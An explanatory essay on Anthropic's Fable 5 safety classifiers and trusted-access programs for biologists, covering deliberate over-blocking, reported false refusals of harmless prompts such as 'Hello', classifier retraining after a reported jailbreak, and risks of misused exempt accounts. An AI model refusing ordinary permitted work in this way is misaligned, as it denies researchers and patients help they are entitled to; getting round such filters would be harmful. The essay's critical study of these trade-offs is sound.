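Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the model's cybersecurity filters as an example to explain why the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A classifier is most likely to make mistakes near its threshold. With a wide margin, the requests near the threshold are mostly harmless, so a mistake there is less likely to let something dangerous through. The margin also helps against weak jailbreaks, which may unlock only requests that were safe to answer anyway.

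For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier release. In biology, it did so because the model was more capable. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model could give a malicious person significant uplift, a stronger claim than the company had made about Claude Opus 4. Refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic released Fable 5 for other kinds of work and accepted many false positives in biology.

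In Anthropic's own apps, the system passed blocked questions to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Claude Opus 5, so users could still get an answer. This greatly reduces the harm of a false positive for someone who wants to understand a blood test, since the weaker model can explain it too, but it helps less when a researcher has a problem that only the stronger model can solve.

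Complaints began almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, in The Register, quoted Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who said the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user asked Anthropic to let the model work on laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research.

Silicon Canals reported that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider had triggered the filter with basic questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, triggered it in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, by typing only "Hello". Claude Code can also give the model information about a user's project, so the filter may have reacted to that rather than to the greeting. If so, someone who models diseases would keep triggering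 the filter just by working on their project.

These are individual complaints and informal tests. They show that the filter was extremely broad, but they can't show how much research it disrupted.

The switch to a weaker model also caused trouble for people who test AI systems. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to avoid crediting Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8.

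### Anthropic's reply to the complaints

Anthropic acknowledged that the restrictions would frustrate biologists and narrowed them on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

This suggests that most of what the original filter blocked was harmless by Anthropic's own standards, because the new filter is still meant to catch harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic was less precise about what the change might let through, saying it had checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

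The update mainly helped patients, students and healthcare workers. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could use only Opus-class models.

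Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before Claude has written anything, although it does not charge for such blocks in most other subjects. It says that the charge makes coordinated attacks on the safeguards harder and that, as of September 2026, biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives. The charge may discourage someone who sends thousands of test prompts, but biologists also pay it when the classifier blocks a legitimate question by mistake.

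Retraining a classifier to block a new jailbreak can make false positives more common again. In June, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around the old one. The new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also interfered more often with routine programming. The company's earlier retraining experiment also increased false positives on harmless biology questions.

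Later results give a rough idea of how much the filters lower performance on scientific work. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

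A difference of 0.7 percentage points is small, but it is an average over many kinds of science. Anthropic published a protein design score only for Mythos (85.1%). It had blocked molecular design, among other areas, on Fable 5, so the loss for protein designers could be far larger than the average.

### Access for vetted scientists

Both companies use trusted access to try to reduce the burden on biologists. If scientists with a good reason can use a less restricted model, the developer can keep stricter filters for everyone else.

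In 2025, OpenAI announced a program to give users at selected institutions more detailed answers to dual-use questions, such as those that come up in vaccine research. It was still building the program when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". Institutions must already have a service agreement with the company to take part, and OpenAI still blocks help with weaponization and other acute risks.

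By 2026, OpenAI was offering vetted organizations one kind of access to its ordinary models and another to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), access to GPT-Rosalind began in April with US business customers and opened to eligible organizations worldwide on 11 September. Organizations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems. Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reported that OpenAI was also offering US federal agencies early access.

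OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists the conditions for trusted access to the company's ordinary models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and the research must fit the organization's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health, laboratory support and supervised teaching. The organization also needs channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats.

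A large drug company probably has all of this already. A small university laboratory may have to set some of it up, and a researcher without an institution apparently can't qualify. The filters may therefore hinder most the people least able to get an exemption, even if their work is harmless.

Anthropic had been exempting individual customers from its biological filters since 2025, but scientists had to wait for access to its strongest models. In early September 2026, R&D World described the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic had developed with the US government, as invitation-only and limited to selected American organizations. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the program, which also covers some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes the program's safeguards as "more permissive for biology-related work", so some restrictions still apply.

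Biologists therefore waited about three months after the launch of Fable 5 for even limited access to the same capabilities. Anthropic could have spared them much of this burden by having the program ready at launch.

### When a trusted account is misused

Every exemption also creates a risk, because an attacker could steal the exempt account or a vetted scientist could misuse their own. These accounts become more valuable as the models improve. On one test of predicting how RNA sequences behave, GPT-Rosalind's best of ten attempts beat 95% of the human experts' scores.

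The risk grows with the number of exempt users. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing their access or losing control of it. A program with 10,000 users would then have about a 63% chance of at least one such case in a year. Anthropic had allowed up to 10,000 exemptions at a single life sciences company. Most cases would probably involve curiosity or ordinary theft rather than a weapons project, but the company would still have to investigate each one to find out.

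OpenAI requires customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. It can suspend access, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the rules. These terms give organizations good reason to choose their users carefully. But the 24 hours start only once somebody suspects a problem, and by then an attacker may already have what they need. One of the users Anthropic caught wrote a substantial grant application with Claude in about an hour.

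Monitoring vetted users after approval can help, because their requests should match the work they were approved for. A vaccine researcher who starts asking about an unrelated toxin may have changed projects, or someone else may be using the account. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Some customers don't want an AI company to store their unpublished research, so Anthropic is developing a system that runs the same automated checks on data in the customer's own storage.

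Vetting is also better at confirming who people are than what they intend to do. An institution can have a real laboratory, a respectable mission and good security, and still employ someone who wants to misuse the model. So OpenAI's continued block on weaponization help for approved scientists is a more important safeguard than the application form. The block does little to hinder honest researchers, because OpenAI counts as weaponization only help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use.
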